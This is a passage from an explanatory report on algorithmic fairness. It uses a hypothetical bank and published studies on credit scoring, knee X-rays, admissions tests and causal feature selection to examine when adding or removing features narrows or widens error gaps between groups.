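At the one-column bank, for example, borrowers in the same age group all look identical when the bank sees only account type, so C is zero for both the young and the old. In each age group, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have a clean rent record. The sum is smallest at u = 0.5, where it equals √(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so adding rent histories raises C to −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for both groups. For a group in which half repay, neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate can exceed e^(−C) under the best cut-off. Here that ceiling is 60%, well above the actual rates of 10%,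 but it falls as separability rises.

Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature raises a group's C exactly when it is still related to the outcome among members of the group who have the same existing features. In symbols, the condition is I(X′; Y | X, Z = z) > 0, where X′ is the new feature, Y the outcome, X the existing features and Z the group. Conditional mutual information, I, measures how much X′ reveals about Y once X is known. The result follows from the formula for C, because a new feature splits each term of the sum into several smaller ones, one for each value of the feature. These add up to the old term if the feature has the same distribution among the repayers and defaulters that the term covers, and to less if it doesn't.

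A feature can therefore be a good predictor of repayment and still be useless to the bank. Annual income, for instance, adds nothing to a file that already contains monthly income. A feature can also be unrelated to repayment overall but useful alongside job history. For example, having recently moved house might be a good sign among people with a new job and a bad sign among everyone else. The feature must also add information within the group that the bank wants to help, so rent histories would barely change C for young borrowers who mostly live with their parents.

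The theorem assumes that the bank knows the true distributions, as if it had unlimited rows, so it leaves out the variance that a new column adds when the file is small. It is also about C, which can rise without any change in the error rate. Suppose a new column splits a set of young borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying into some with a 90% chance and others with a 70% chance. Their C goes up, but a bank that approves anyone above 60% will still approve all of them, so its error rate stays the same.

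Equal separability doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. Dutta and colleagues show that, by their measure, the best models treat two equally separable groups alike, but they assume that half of each group has the outcome. When the bank used only account type, C was zero for both age groups, yet it approved all the old applicants and refused all the young ones because the base rates differed.

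### From one group's accuracy to the gap between two

The theorem is about one group's accuracy, while the gap depends on two groups. A numerical example from Dutta and colleagues shows the difference. It uses exam scores, but the numbers work equally well for credit scores.

Suppose half of each age group repays. Repayers score 4 on average in both groups, while defaulters average 0 among older borrowers and 1 among young borrowers. Scores around each average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For curves like these, C is the squared distance between the two averages divided by 8, which gives 16/8 = 2 for older borrowers and 9/8 for young borrowers.

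The best cut-off is midway between the two averages, at 2 for older borrowers and 2.5 for young ones. The bank makes a mistake when a borrower's score strays from the average it should be near toward the other one, by more than half the distance between them. This happens to 2.3% of older borrowers and 6.7% of young ones.

Now add a feature that follows the same kind of bell curve and whose random scatter is unrelated to the score's. If the score separates repayers from defaulters by a distance d and the feature separates them by s, the two together separate them by √(d² + s²). Dutta and colleagues give the disadvantaged group a feature with s = 1, which raises its C from 9/8 to 10/8. The table shows what this and some other features would do to the error rates:

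| Feature's distance for the young | Feature's distance for the old | Best error rate, young | Best error rate, old | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new feature | No new feature | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| 1 | Not collected | 5.7% | 2.3% | 3.4 |
| 2.65 | Not collected | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.4% | 1.3% | 5.1 |

A feature that the bank collects only for the young narrows the gap, but it would have to be almost as informative as the original score to close it (2.65 against 3). A feature that is equally informative about both age groups also narrows the gap, because the model starts with more errors about the young to remove. However, the bank still errs about 2.9 times as often on the young, which is almost the same ratio as before.

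The feature in the last row satisfies the theorem's condition in both groups and makes the bank more accurate about both, yet it widens the gap. A less lopsided feature can also widen it. When the distance for the young is 0.5, the gap grows whenever the distance for the old exceeds about 0.9.

If the bank rejected that feature, it would keep the gap smaller only by making more mistakes about everyone. This is hard to justify if the bank can lend to all who qualify, but easier if it has a fixed number of loans, because greater certainty about older applicants could then leave fewer loans for young ones.

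Even a feature that leaves most of the gap in place can let the bank equalise one kind of error with fewer errors overall. With the score alone, the bank could lower the cut-off for the young from 2.5 to 2. Their false negative rate would then match the older group's 2.3%, but their false positive rate would be 15.9%, and their overall error rate would rise from 6.7% to 9.1%. With the extra feature from the second row of the table, the bank could get the same false negative rate with a false positive rate of 12.3% and an overall error rate of 7.3%.

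Dutta and colleagues point out that a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate for the young if young defaulters averaged 0, as older ones do. They prove that some "ideal" dataset of this kind always exists, and argue that researchers should measure accuracy on it, since fairness would then not reduce accuracy. But the proof doesn't establish that the young defaulters' higher scores are a distortion. If the scores are right, the ideal dataset doesn't describe real borrowers, and the bank needs better information about them.

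### Equal measurement error, unequal results

In that example, the score is less accurate for the young than for the old. But Khani and Liang found that features that are equally inaccurate for everyone can also favour one group.

Their worked example fits an exam that is meant to measure students' knowledge. Two-thirds of the students belong to a green group, whose knowledge averages 1, and one-third to an orange group, whose knowledge averages 4. The exam adds random error of the same size to everyone's result. The best straight-line prediction is then

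predicted knowledge = 6/11 + 8/11 × exam result.

Because of the random error, the model pulls every prediction towards the overall average of 2. On average it predicts 1.27 for green students, which is 0.27 too high, and 3.45 for orange students, which is 0.55 too low. These average errors differ by 0.82, which is the random error's share of the variance in exam results (3/11) multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages (3). This gap doesn't depend on the number of students, so adding rows would not narrow it.

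More measurements would narrow the difference between the groups. Khani and Liang treat an unrecorded feature as one measured with infinite error. Without any exam, the model would predict 2 for everyone, and the difference would be 3. One exam reduces it to 0.82. If the students sat a second exam with independent error and the model averaged the results, the difference would fall to 0.47. The second exam tests nothing new, but it meets the condition for a useful feature because it corrects some of the luck in the first. Khani and Liang suggest repeated measurement as a remedy and conclude that a separate model for each group would not solve the problem.

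Adding each student's group as a feature would bring the average error to zero in both groups. However, the model would then predict 1.8 more for an orange student than for a green one with the same exam result.

Whether the model underestimates or overestimates a group depends on whether the group is above or below average. The model underestimates orange students because they know more than average. In lending, it would tend to overestimate a group with low incomes, and the bank would lend to some people who can't afford to repay. A more accurate income column could then improve the decisions but reduce the group's approvals.

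Khani and Liang also removed features one after another from their three real datasets, the reverse of the bank's purchase. With fewer features, the difference in average error between groups grew for American communities grouped by race, law students grouped by race and secondary-school pupils grouped by sex, but not for law students grouped by sex, where the two groups had almost the same averages. This is good evidence that extra features can narrow a gap between groups with different averages, although the models were all linear and the result applies to models without access to group membership.

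### Credit files that reveal less about some borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined whether American credit scores are less informative about disadvantaged borrowers. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records and marketing data, and inferred ethnicity from names and addresses. They tested how well a commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted which mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers used other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

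The score's AUC, which measures how well it ranks applicants by risk, was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The difference by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.787 for the poorest quarter and 0.868 for everyone else.

To find the cause, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports. The AUC of their gradient-boosting model was 0.047 lower for minority applicants. The difference was 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group and 0.046 when they gave the two groups equal weight. The smaller number of minority applicants wasn't the problem either. When they cut the non-minority training sample to the size of the minority one, the non-minority AUC fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this leaves noise as the most likely cause.

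Blattner and Nelson estimate that differences in the content of credit files account for 46% of the gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. People with past defaults were also harder to predict, and minority applicants were more likely to have them.

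Most of the rest came from people with clean files, whose first default is hard to foresee. One possible reason was that disadvantaged borrowers use payday lenders, who often don't report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson therefore added data on payday loans from a specialist bureau, but the gap did not shrink. Earlier research had found that payday borrowers tend to fall behind on ordinary debts as well, so the new columns may have repeated what the files already showed. Another possible reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings. Part of the gap would then come from events after the application, such as losing a job, which few columns could predict.

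Blattner and Nelson also built an economic model of mortgage lending to estimate what better information would achieve. In one simulation, they made the credit score as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for everyone else:

| Applicants | Approval rate now | Approval rate with equal precision | Gap to other applicants now | Gap with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
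| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

According to the paper's summary, equal precision can reduce disparities in approval rates by about half. In the table, this holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones. More precise scores also identified bad risks among low-income applicants, so the share of approved borrowers whom a fully informed lender would have refused fell from 9.9% to 5.5%. A feature can therefore make decisions about a group much more accurate without getting many more of its members approved.

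A second simulation left lenders with only the credit score, removing other information such as an applicant's debts relative to income. Having the extra information narrowed one gap between groups and widened another. The share of refused applicants who deserved approval was higher for minorities, and the extra information cut the difference from 10.2 percentage points to 6.5. The share of approved applicants who should have been refused was also higher for minorities, but this difference grew from 5.3 points to 11.3. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including bell-curve distributions of risk and perfect competition between lenders, so the direction of the changes is more credible than their size.

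Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about what a better model can do with existing data. Their machine learning model predicted default among young, low-income and minority borrowers more accurately than a widely used credit score, and improved these groups' standing. They attribute this to the model's better performance on low-quality data. The two studies can be reconciled, because Blattner and Nelson's gradient-boosting model also beat the commercial score for minority applicants in the same test, raising the AUC from 0.774 to 0.840. But it improved almost as much for everyone else, from 0.829 to 0.887, so most of the gap remained.

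### Bank-account records as the new columns

If thin credit files are the problem, one remedy is to use information other than past borrowing. Lenders increasingly use cash-flow data, which record the money going into and out of an applicant's bank accounts. These data can show income, savings and regular bills even for someone who has rarely borrowed.

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested such data on 424,546 Americans who had opened a new credit account in 2018 or early 2019. They turned the bank records into 1,976 features, such as the number of days with a negative balance. They then built models with and without these features to predict who would seriously default within a year, using both logistic regression and machine learning (gradient boosting). They compared the models on 107,789 people who had opened their accounts in months excluded from the training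 data.

Adding the new columns to a machine-learning model that already used credit-bureau data raised its overall AUC only slightly, from 0.883 to 0.885. At a cut-off typical of mainstream lenders, approvals rose from 67.7% to 68.2%.

The effect on the gaps between groups varied with the type of model. The table gives the difference in AUC between white consumers and Black and Hispanic ones, and between those with incomes above and below $51,000:

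| Comparison | Racial gap without cash-flow data | Racial gap with it | Income gap without it | Income gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-bureau data, logistic regression | 0.0245 | 0.0258 | 0.0485 | 0.0485 |
| Credit-bureau data, machine learning | 0.0142 | 0.0119 | 0.0413 | 0.0367 |
| Credit score alone, then logistic regression | 0.0135 | 0.0136 | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |
| Credit score alone, then machine learning | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 0.0461 | 0.0446 |

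The new columns left the gaps unchanged or widened them very slightly with logistic regression, but all four gaps narrowed with machine learning. The second row changes only the data, while the last row combines the effect of the data with that of a more flexible model.

The composition of the credit files may explain the difference. In the logistic model with bureau data, the cash-flow features raised the AUC by 0.013 for people with clean files, meaning no serious delinquency, and hardly changed it for everyone else. Blattner and Nelson found most of the unexplained gap among people with clean files, so the features helped where most of the gap was. But 71% of the white consumers in the sample had clean files, against 57% of the Black and Hispanic consumers, so white consumers had more to gain. In the machine-learning model, the improvement was spread more evenly across files with and without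 a serious delinquency, and the racial gap narrowed. The logistic models also typically kept only 10 to 20 of the cash-flow features, while the machine-learning models could use all of them.

Changing the model narrowed the racial gap more than adding the data did. With bureau data alone, switching from logistic regression to machine learning cut the gap from 0.0245 to 0.0142. Blattner and Nelson found almost no such effect, with a gap of 0.049 under logistic regression and 0.047 under gradient boosting. A lender can't assume that either result will hold for its own applicants.

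The changes from cash-flow data are also small enough to be partly due to chance. The test sample probably contained only about 450 Black and Hispanic people who defaulted, so a few of them could account for a shift of 0.002 in the gap. More importantly, the sample left out most of the people cash-flow data should help. Everyone in it had both a bank account and a loan, 87% had incomes above $51,000, and only about 3,000 of those with a credit score had two or fewer credit accounts. Zhao and Cochran believe the benefits would have been larger if the sample had included more people with little or no credit history, but acknowledge their data can't confirm this. The study is fair evidence that cash-flow data add little for established borrowers, but weak evidence about anyone else.

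### Knee X-rays and unexplained pain

Sometimes the missing information has already been collected, but the usual measures don't capture it. Black and poorer patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the standard grading system doesn't measure.

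Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*. They trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain directly from X-ray images instead of from a radiologist's grade. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the training data came from 2,877 people and the validation data from another 1,295, all of whom had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Many had several X-rays, for a total of about 36,000 observations. The researchers measured the disparity as the difference in average pain between groups after allowing for severity, and compared the disparity that remained when they used the radiologist's grade as the measure of severity with the disparity that remained when they used the network's prediction.

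*Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than the traditional measures. The radiologists' grades explained 9% of the racial disparity in pain, while the network's predictions explained 43%. This fits Khani and Liang's analysis of imprecise measures. A grade reduces an image to one of a few categories, and some of the discarded information seems to matter more for Black patients' pain. More than half of the disparity remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may still be important.

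The study is a less clear test of adding features because it also changed the label. Radiologists' grades follow an existing definition of severity, while the network learned from what patients said about their own pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* stresses that the researchers built the model specifically to remedy a disparity, and the choice of label served that purpose. A network trained on the same images to imitate the radiologists' grades would probably have missed the same things the grades miss.

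Pierson and colleagues also found that the network explained more of the disparity when it had learned from a racially and socioeconomically diverse group of patients. The images contained the relevant details for everyone, but the network needed examples from the affected groups to learn which details are associated with pain. A hospital that trained the same network mainly on white, well-off patients would have lost much of the benefit, even with all the extra information in the X-rays.

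## Whether the added feature may be correlated with the protected attribute

Many features that help predict repayment also reveal something about a borrower's age. Feffer and colleagues recommend adding features to remedy biased data, but only features that are not correlated with protected attributes. A bank that followed this advice strictly would have to exclude many useful features, including the rent histories that closed its gap in error rates.

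The condition is a conjecture meant to explain why Adult and Ricci did not fit the team's theory despite their strong predictors. The team's supporting tables list how much a model relied on each feature. In Adult, being married to a civilian spouse had an importance of 0.42, and education came second with 0.05. These figures don't measure how closely each feature was related to sex or race. Credit-g, which the team regards as good data, also seems to contain many proxies for age, since Ceccon and colleagues could predict age group well from its other columns.

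### Two features that reveal age equally well

Proxies are still worth worrying about. Suppose the first bank has no features, so every applicant scores 0.70, and it approves anyone who scores at least 0.69. It then finds out who has a landline. Among older borrowers 70% have one, and among younger borrowers 50% do, but within each age group people with landlines repay no more often than people without. Since landline owners tend to be older, 71% of them repay, compared with 68% of everyone else. The bank now refuses everyone without a landline. It has learned nothing about individuals except a hint of their age, and disparate impact has fallen from 1 to 0.71.

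Clean rent records are distributed by age in exactly the same way: 70% of older borrowers have one and 50% of the young. They therefore have the same correlation with age and lead to the same approval rates, but the bank makes very different mistakes:

| Feature the bank uses | Approved (older / young) | Disparate impact | Repayers refused (older / young) | Defaulters approved (older / young) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
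| None | 100% / 100% | 1 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Landline | 70% / 50% | 0.71 | 30% / 50% | 70% / 50% |
| Rent record | 70% / 50% | 0.71 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Employer's reference | 70% / 70% | 1 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 50% |

The employer's reference shows what can happen if the bank insists on a feature unrelated to age. In both age groups, 70% of borrowers have a good reference, but 75% of older borrowers repay and only 50% of young borrowers do. A good reference can therefore be equally common in both groups only if the reference is wrong more often about one of them. Here, half of the young defaulters have a good reference, compared with a tenth of the older ones.

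Suppose a yes-or-no feature is more common among repayers than among defaulters, and is equally accurate about both groups, meaning that its rate among repayers is the same in each group and so is its rate among defaulters. By the formula for approval rates in the first section, the feature must be more common overall in the group where more people repay. It must therefore be correlated with group membership whenever base rates differ.

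The warning therefore applies much better to disparate impact than to error gaps. Better predictions move approval rates towards the base rates of 75% and 50%, so someone who wants equal approval rates has reason to be wary of features that reflect that difference. For equal error rates, the relevant question is whether a feature separates repayers from defaulters within each group, which can't be judged from its correlation with age.

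Even for disparate impact, the effect depends on what the file already contains. Adding rent records to the one-column bank's file, for instance, raised disparate impact. In Adult, other columns already predict sex very accurately, so one more proxy can add little information about it.

### Removing a proxy

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting an existing correlated feature to prevent harm can backfire, even if that feature adds no information to the others. The proof concerns linear models with more features than training examples. Many rules fit such a small sample perfectly, and training tends to find the one with the smallest weights.

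In one of their examples, the outcome is twice the sum of three features, so the correct weights are 2, 2 and 2. A fourth, "spurious" feature equals the first feature, plus twice the second, minus twice the third. The only training example has a 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second and third, so the outcome is 2 and the spurious feature is 1. A model without the spurious feature learns the weights 2, 0 and 0. A model with it can fit the example using smaller weights, 1 on the first feature and 1 on the spurious one, which is equivalent to weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the original three. This model happens to get the second weight right, but its third weight is further from the correct value. Deleting the spurious feature therefore raises errors for people who differ mainly in the second feature and lowers them for people who differ mainly in the third.

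Khani and Liang prove that deleting the spurious feature can help or hurt even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that the feature and the outcome are unrelated. The effect depends on how the other features vary in the training data and among the people the model will assess.

They also ran experiments with images and text. They trained one model on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with or without a feature for whether the celebrity wore earrings. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 83.5% to 82.5%. But it raised accuracy from 33% to 59% for people who wore earrings without lipstick, and lowered it from 95% to 84% for people who wore both.

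In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to detect toxic online comments and removed 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference in accuracy between comments with different terms fell from 70.1 percentage points to 28.4 for toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones. Despite the paper's title, this looks like a good result for anyone concerned about gaps, but some of the harm fell on a group that the change was supposed to protect. The model became 19 points more accurate on harmless comments containing the word "gay" but 40 points less accurate on toxic ones, so it missed far more of the abuse.

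Deleting one proxy can also make a model rely more on others. The lipstick model correctly classified 37% of the people who wore only earrings when it could also use hair colour, and 33% when it could not. If a bank deletes account type, its model may put more weight on years in the job, which young borrowers have had less time to accumulate.

Deleting a redundant feature should do less damage as the training set grows. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that models with and without the spurious feature became more alike as they learned from more examples. A bank with many rows of data can therefore delete a redundant proxy at little risk. But more rows would not make up for losing rent records, which contain information the other columns lack.

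### Including the protected attribute itself

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that efforts to blind algorithms to race are misguided and may do harm, even though the warning about correlated features would seem to apply most strongly to the protected attribute itself. In their view, a decision maker who cares about fairness should use the same predictions as anyone else but may act on them differently, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. Using data on college admissions, they show that including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

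This can happen when the same feature means different things in different groups, as it did for the job-changers discussed earlier. But the protected attribute can do harm if the model has few other features, as with the one-column bank's model, or if the group is very small, as Rolf and colleagues found.

Using the attribute may also be legally risky. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, examines whether developers who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people have discriminated against white people. Some scholars assume they have, and try to justify the practice under affirmative action law. The article points out that this defence implicitly accepts the charge of discrimination.

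### Dropping an admissions test

American universities have long argued publicly about removing a feature correlated with protected attributes. Critics of the SAT and ACT, the standardised tests for college applicants, say the scores favour wealthier students and show racial gaps. The University of California stopped considering them, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropped its test requirement during the pandemic and reinstated it in 2022.

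*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models the decision mathematically. Students belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group B, and true skill follows the same bell curve in both. The school can't observe skill directly, only several features such as grades, recommendation letters and a test score, each equal to the student's skill plus random error. The school knows each student's group and corrects for any feature that is too low or too high on average for that group. It then estimates each student's skill and admits those with the highest estimates.

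What the school can't correct for is a difference in how informative the features are. The precision of a feature is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the precisions of a student's features add up to a total, P. If skill has variance σ², the school's estimates for a group have variance

σ² × P / (1/σ² + P).

When P is small for a group, the school pulls every estimate for that group towards the average, because it can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or luck. Few students from the group then look exceptional, and a selective school admits fewer of them even though the groups are equally skilled.

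Whether dropping the test helps group B depends on how much the test adds to each group's other features. Suppose skill has a variance of 1, the groups are of equal size, and two schools each admit the top 10% of students:

| School | Precision of other features (A / B) | Precision of test (A / B) | B's share of places with test | B's share without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 45% | 39% |
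| South | 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 45% | 50% |

When both schools use the test, they admit the same mix of students. At North, the letters and transcripts are much more informative about group A than group B, perhaps because the admissions staff know A's high schools. The test is the only feature that is equally informative about both groups, so dropping it reduces B's share. At South, the other features are equally informative about both groups and the test causes the inequality, so dropping it raises B's share to parity.

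Garg and colleagues give the exact condition. With r for the precision of a group's remaining features and t for that of the test, their formula can take the form

t / [r × (1/σ² + r + t)].

Dropping the test raises B's share when this quantity is larger for A than for B. At North it is 0.07 for A and 0.33 for B, and at South 0.60 for A and 0.33 for B. The formula doesn't include average test scores, so in this model a large gap in average scores between the groups is no reason to drop the test. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from both groups.

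But some students can't take the test, and a school that requires a score never sees their applications. Garg and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither. If everyone in group A can take the test but only two-thirds of group B can, then B's share at North falls from 45% to about 36%, below the 39% it would get without the test. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the test increases B's share whenever B's access to the test is below a threshold that depends on the precision of all the features.

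In their simulations with application data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure of merit and fairness in some realistic settings and worsened them all in others. The evidence on precision also conflicts. A University of California report found that test scores predicted college success better for underrepresented students than for others, which would make the university resemble North. A 2004 study found that SAT scores revealed more about the later grades of high-income students, which is closer to South. We can't resolve that disagreement with the model, but we can use it to work out what a university needs to measure before dropping a test. The model also assumes that the groups have equal skill. This matters for the bank, because groups with different base rates would not receive equal shares of the loans even if every feature were perfect.

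### When a ban can be justified

A university can choose its own features, whereas a regulator may have to restrict the features available to a lender that cares only about accuracy. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when such a regulator should ban a feature outright. They assume only that regulators prefer lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap between those errors, however they weigh these aims.

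In one example, half the people in each of two groups, Red and Blue, have the outcome an algorithm is meant to predict. With no information about them, the algorithm is wrong about 50% of each group. Adding a feature that lets it predict correctly for all of Red and 60% of Blue lowers their error rates to 0% and 40%, but opens a gap of 40 points between them. A regulator who cares above all about equality would ban the feature, even though the ban raises the error rate for both groups. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of the subjects showed a similar preference, choosing payments that were more equal but left everyone worse off.

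There is no case for a ban if the algorithm may also use group membership. The regulator could then leave the feature intact for Blue and blur it for Red until both groups have an error rate of 40%, which is as equal as a ban and more accurate. Liang and colleagues prove that once group membership is available, every regulator can do better than banning another feature, provided that the feature would change the best decision for some members of the worse-served group. This is a better argument against bans than for blurring, because a bank would have trouble explaining to older customers why it had blurred their records.

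Whether to ban group membership itself as a feature depends on a property called group balance. Features are balanced if each group's most accurate rule makes fewer errors about that group than about the other. This is likely when some features are informative about the young and others about the old. If the features are clearly balanced, banning group membership leaves every regulator worse off under mild conditions. If the features instead describe one group better than the other, some regulators gain nothing from including group membership.

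Balance also affects the choice between adding rows and adding columns. When the features describe one group better, narrowing the gap further may eventually require making more errors about both groups. Liang and colleagues point out that acquiring features that restore the balance would remove the need to consider this trade-off. For the bank, that means looking for columns that are especially informative about young borrowers, even if those columns are correlated with age.

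The results also suggest that banning the use of race makes banning test scores more attractive. Liang and colleagues predicted that if the US Supreme Court ended affirmative action, some universities would have more reason to exclude the scores. The Court has since ruled against race-based affirmative action, and Garg and colleagues report that more colleges are expected to drop their test requirements permanently.

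### A causal test for new features

A bank that wants a stricter rule than "check whether it helps" could ask how the protected attribute comes to be related to a feature. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, propose a procedure for deciding which new columns to add. Someone must first declare some features admissible, meaning that the protected attribute may legitimately influence decisions through them. In a loan application, these might be the type and length of the loan that the applicant chose. The procedure then has two phases:

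1. Accept a new feature if it is unrelated to the protected attribute among people with the same values of the admissible features, or of some subset of them.
2. From the features left over, accept any that are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same admissible features and the same features from phase 1.

The method rejects all other features. Phase 1 admits a feature that is correlated with age only because of, for example, the length of loan that young people choose. Phase 2 admits features that reveal the protected attribute but that an ideal model would ignore because they add nothing to its predictions. Under certain assumptions, Galhotra and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained on the accepted features is causally fair, meaning that changing someone's protected attribute could change the decision only through an admissible feature. One assumption rules out coincidences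 such as two columns that are each unrelated to age but together reveal it.

When there are many features, testing each one separately produces false alarms. In a simulation with 1,000 features, one-by-one testing wrongly dropped about 47 that were unrelated to the protected attribute. A faster version tests features in batches and splits a batch only if it fails. It reduced the mistakes to fewer than five, and on the German credit data it needed 81 tests instead of 525.

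Galhotra and colleagues compared their causal method with several others on medical, credit, reoffending and income data. A model that used every feature was the most accurate but had the largest gaps in error rates. One that used only the admissible features was fairer but much less accurate. The causal method kept most of the accuracy and had small gaps. *Fair Causal Feature Selection*, a later method in the same tradition, was fairer than eight other selection methods on seven datasets and comparably accurate, according to its 2023 paper.

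These results are the best evidence that screening out proxies can narrow error gaps as well as gaps in approval rates. They suggest that many columns in the standard datasets, like the landline, add more information about group membership than about individuals. But the experiments removed columns from a wide table, so they don't show that a bank should reject a particular new column.

The procedure could even choose badly for a bank that wants equal error rates. If the bank declares nothing admissible, the procedure accepts the employer's reference, which is unrelated to age, and rejects the rent record, which is related to both age and repayment. The bank would then approve half of the young defaulters and a tenth of the older ones, whereas rent records would have given it equal error rates. Declaring rent records admissible reverses the choice. To decide whether to do so, the bank has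 to judge whether young people's shorter or poorer rent histories are a fair reason to refuse them loans, which cannot be determined by testing for correlation.

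## Who must supply the extra information, and at what cost

A bank that buys the records of 200 more young borrowers pays once and needs no new information about future applicants. If it buys rent histories instead, it has to buy one for each of the 1,000 people already in its file and for everyone who applies later. At $10 a history and 2,000 applicants a year, that would cost $10,000 at the start and another $20,000 every year.

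Some past borrowers will have moved away or won't reply. The bank could instead collect the information only from new applicants, but it would then have to wait years to learn which of them repaid. Cooper (2020) points out in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that a useful feature may also not exist, or may cost too much.

### When the new column has gaps

The people whose information is hardest to find often belong to the group the bank wants to help. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which about one in seven American households had an unmet need for small loans. Many of them had little or no formal credit history, although most had regular incomes and usually paid their bills on time. Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among them.

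Suppose the bank can get rent histories for all its older borrowers but only half of the young ones, and that young people without a history repay as often as other young people. It still approves anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. What happens to the young then depends on how the bank treats a blank:

| Rent histories of young borrowers | Young repayers refused | Young defaulters approved | Error rate, young |
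|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half missing, blanks scored at the young average (50%) | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Half missing, blanks filled in with the commonest value ("clean") | 5% | 55% | 30% |

The first way of handling blanks refuses every young person without a history, and the second approves them all. Either way, the error rate is 30% for the young and 10% for the old. The incomplete column still lowers both error rates, which were 50% and 25% with account type alone. But it narrows the gap between the groups only from 25 percentage points to 20, while a complete column would have closed it.

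A blank field can also act as a proxy for age. If only young people lack a rent history, a blank in that field indicates an applicant's age group as reliably as a student account does.

### Asking until the answer is clear

The bank can ask some people for more information than others. Doctors start with a few simple checks and order more tests if the diagnosis is still uncertain. Active feature acquisition applies the same idea to a model's predictions. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) uses it to narrow gaps in error rates and proposes two ways to allocate the questions.

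The first sets a budget for each group. The bank might use five features for every older applicant and nine for every young one, taking them in order of importance. The second sets a budget for each individual by means of a stopping rule:

1. Estimate the applicant's chance of repaying from the features collected so far.
2. If the estimate has reached an upper or a lower threshold, stop and decide.
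3. Otherwise, collect another feature and estimate again. This can be the next feature in a fixed ranking, or the one that the model expects to change this person's estimate most.
4. If no features remain, or new ones have stopped making the prediction noticeably more certain, stop and apply the ordinary cut-off.

Suppose the bank sets the thresholds at 0.15 and 0.85 and starts with account type. Older applicants score 0.75 and young ones 0.50, so the bank asks all of them for a rent history. It can then approve everyone with a clean record and refuse young applicants without one, who score 0.10. Older applicants without a clean record score 0.25, so the bank asks them for something else, perhaps an employer's reference. This second request goes to 30% of the older applicants and none of the young ones.

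With an upper threshold of 0.70, the bank would instead approve every older applicant immediately, including those who will later default, and ask only younger applicants for rent histories. An individual budget therefore doesn't guarantee that both groups face the same number of questions or the same error rates. The bank has to choose thresholds that produce the result it wants.

The method needs a model that can make predictions when some features are missing. Noriega-Campero and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When a tree reaches a question whose answer is missing, the program follows both branches and takes a weighted average of the results. For a young applicant without a rent history, this would give roughly the average for young people, as in the second row of the table above.

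All these extra features are collected at decision time. No new people are added to the training data, and the method as published needs every feature for everyone already in it. The bank would therefore still have to buy rent histories for its 1,000 past borrowers before it could save money on future applicants. Noriega-Campero and colleagues suggest combining their method with one that also chooses new training examples, but they did not test this.

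### Results against randomised corrections

Noriega-Campero and colleagues compared active acquisition with an older remedy that ignores the model's prediction for randomly chosen members of the better-served group. This raises that group's error rate until it matches the other group's. The researchers object that the older remedy discards information the decision maker already has, and that it harms people picked by chance rather than those whose cases were uncertain. It also does not improve decisions about the worse-served group.

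The experiments used four datasets. The largest covered 70,305 Mexican households, with 183 features for predicting which were poor. The others were Adult, German credit and a set of 906 adults, some with heart disease.

The first test required calibrated scores in each group and equality in one kind of error, measured by average scores. Calibration ties a group's errors together. If b is the group's base rate, then

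average shortfall among repayers = (1 − b)/b × average score among defaulters,

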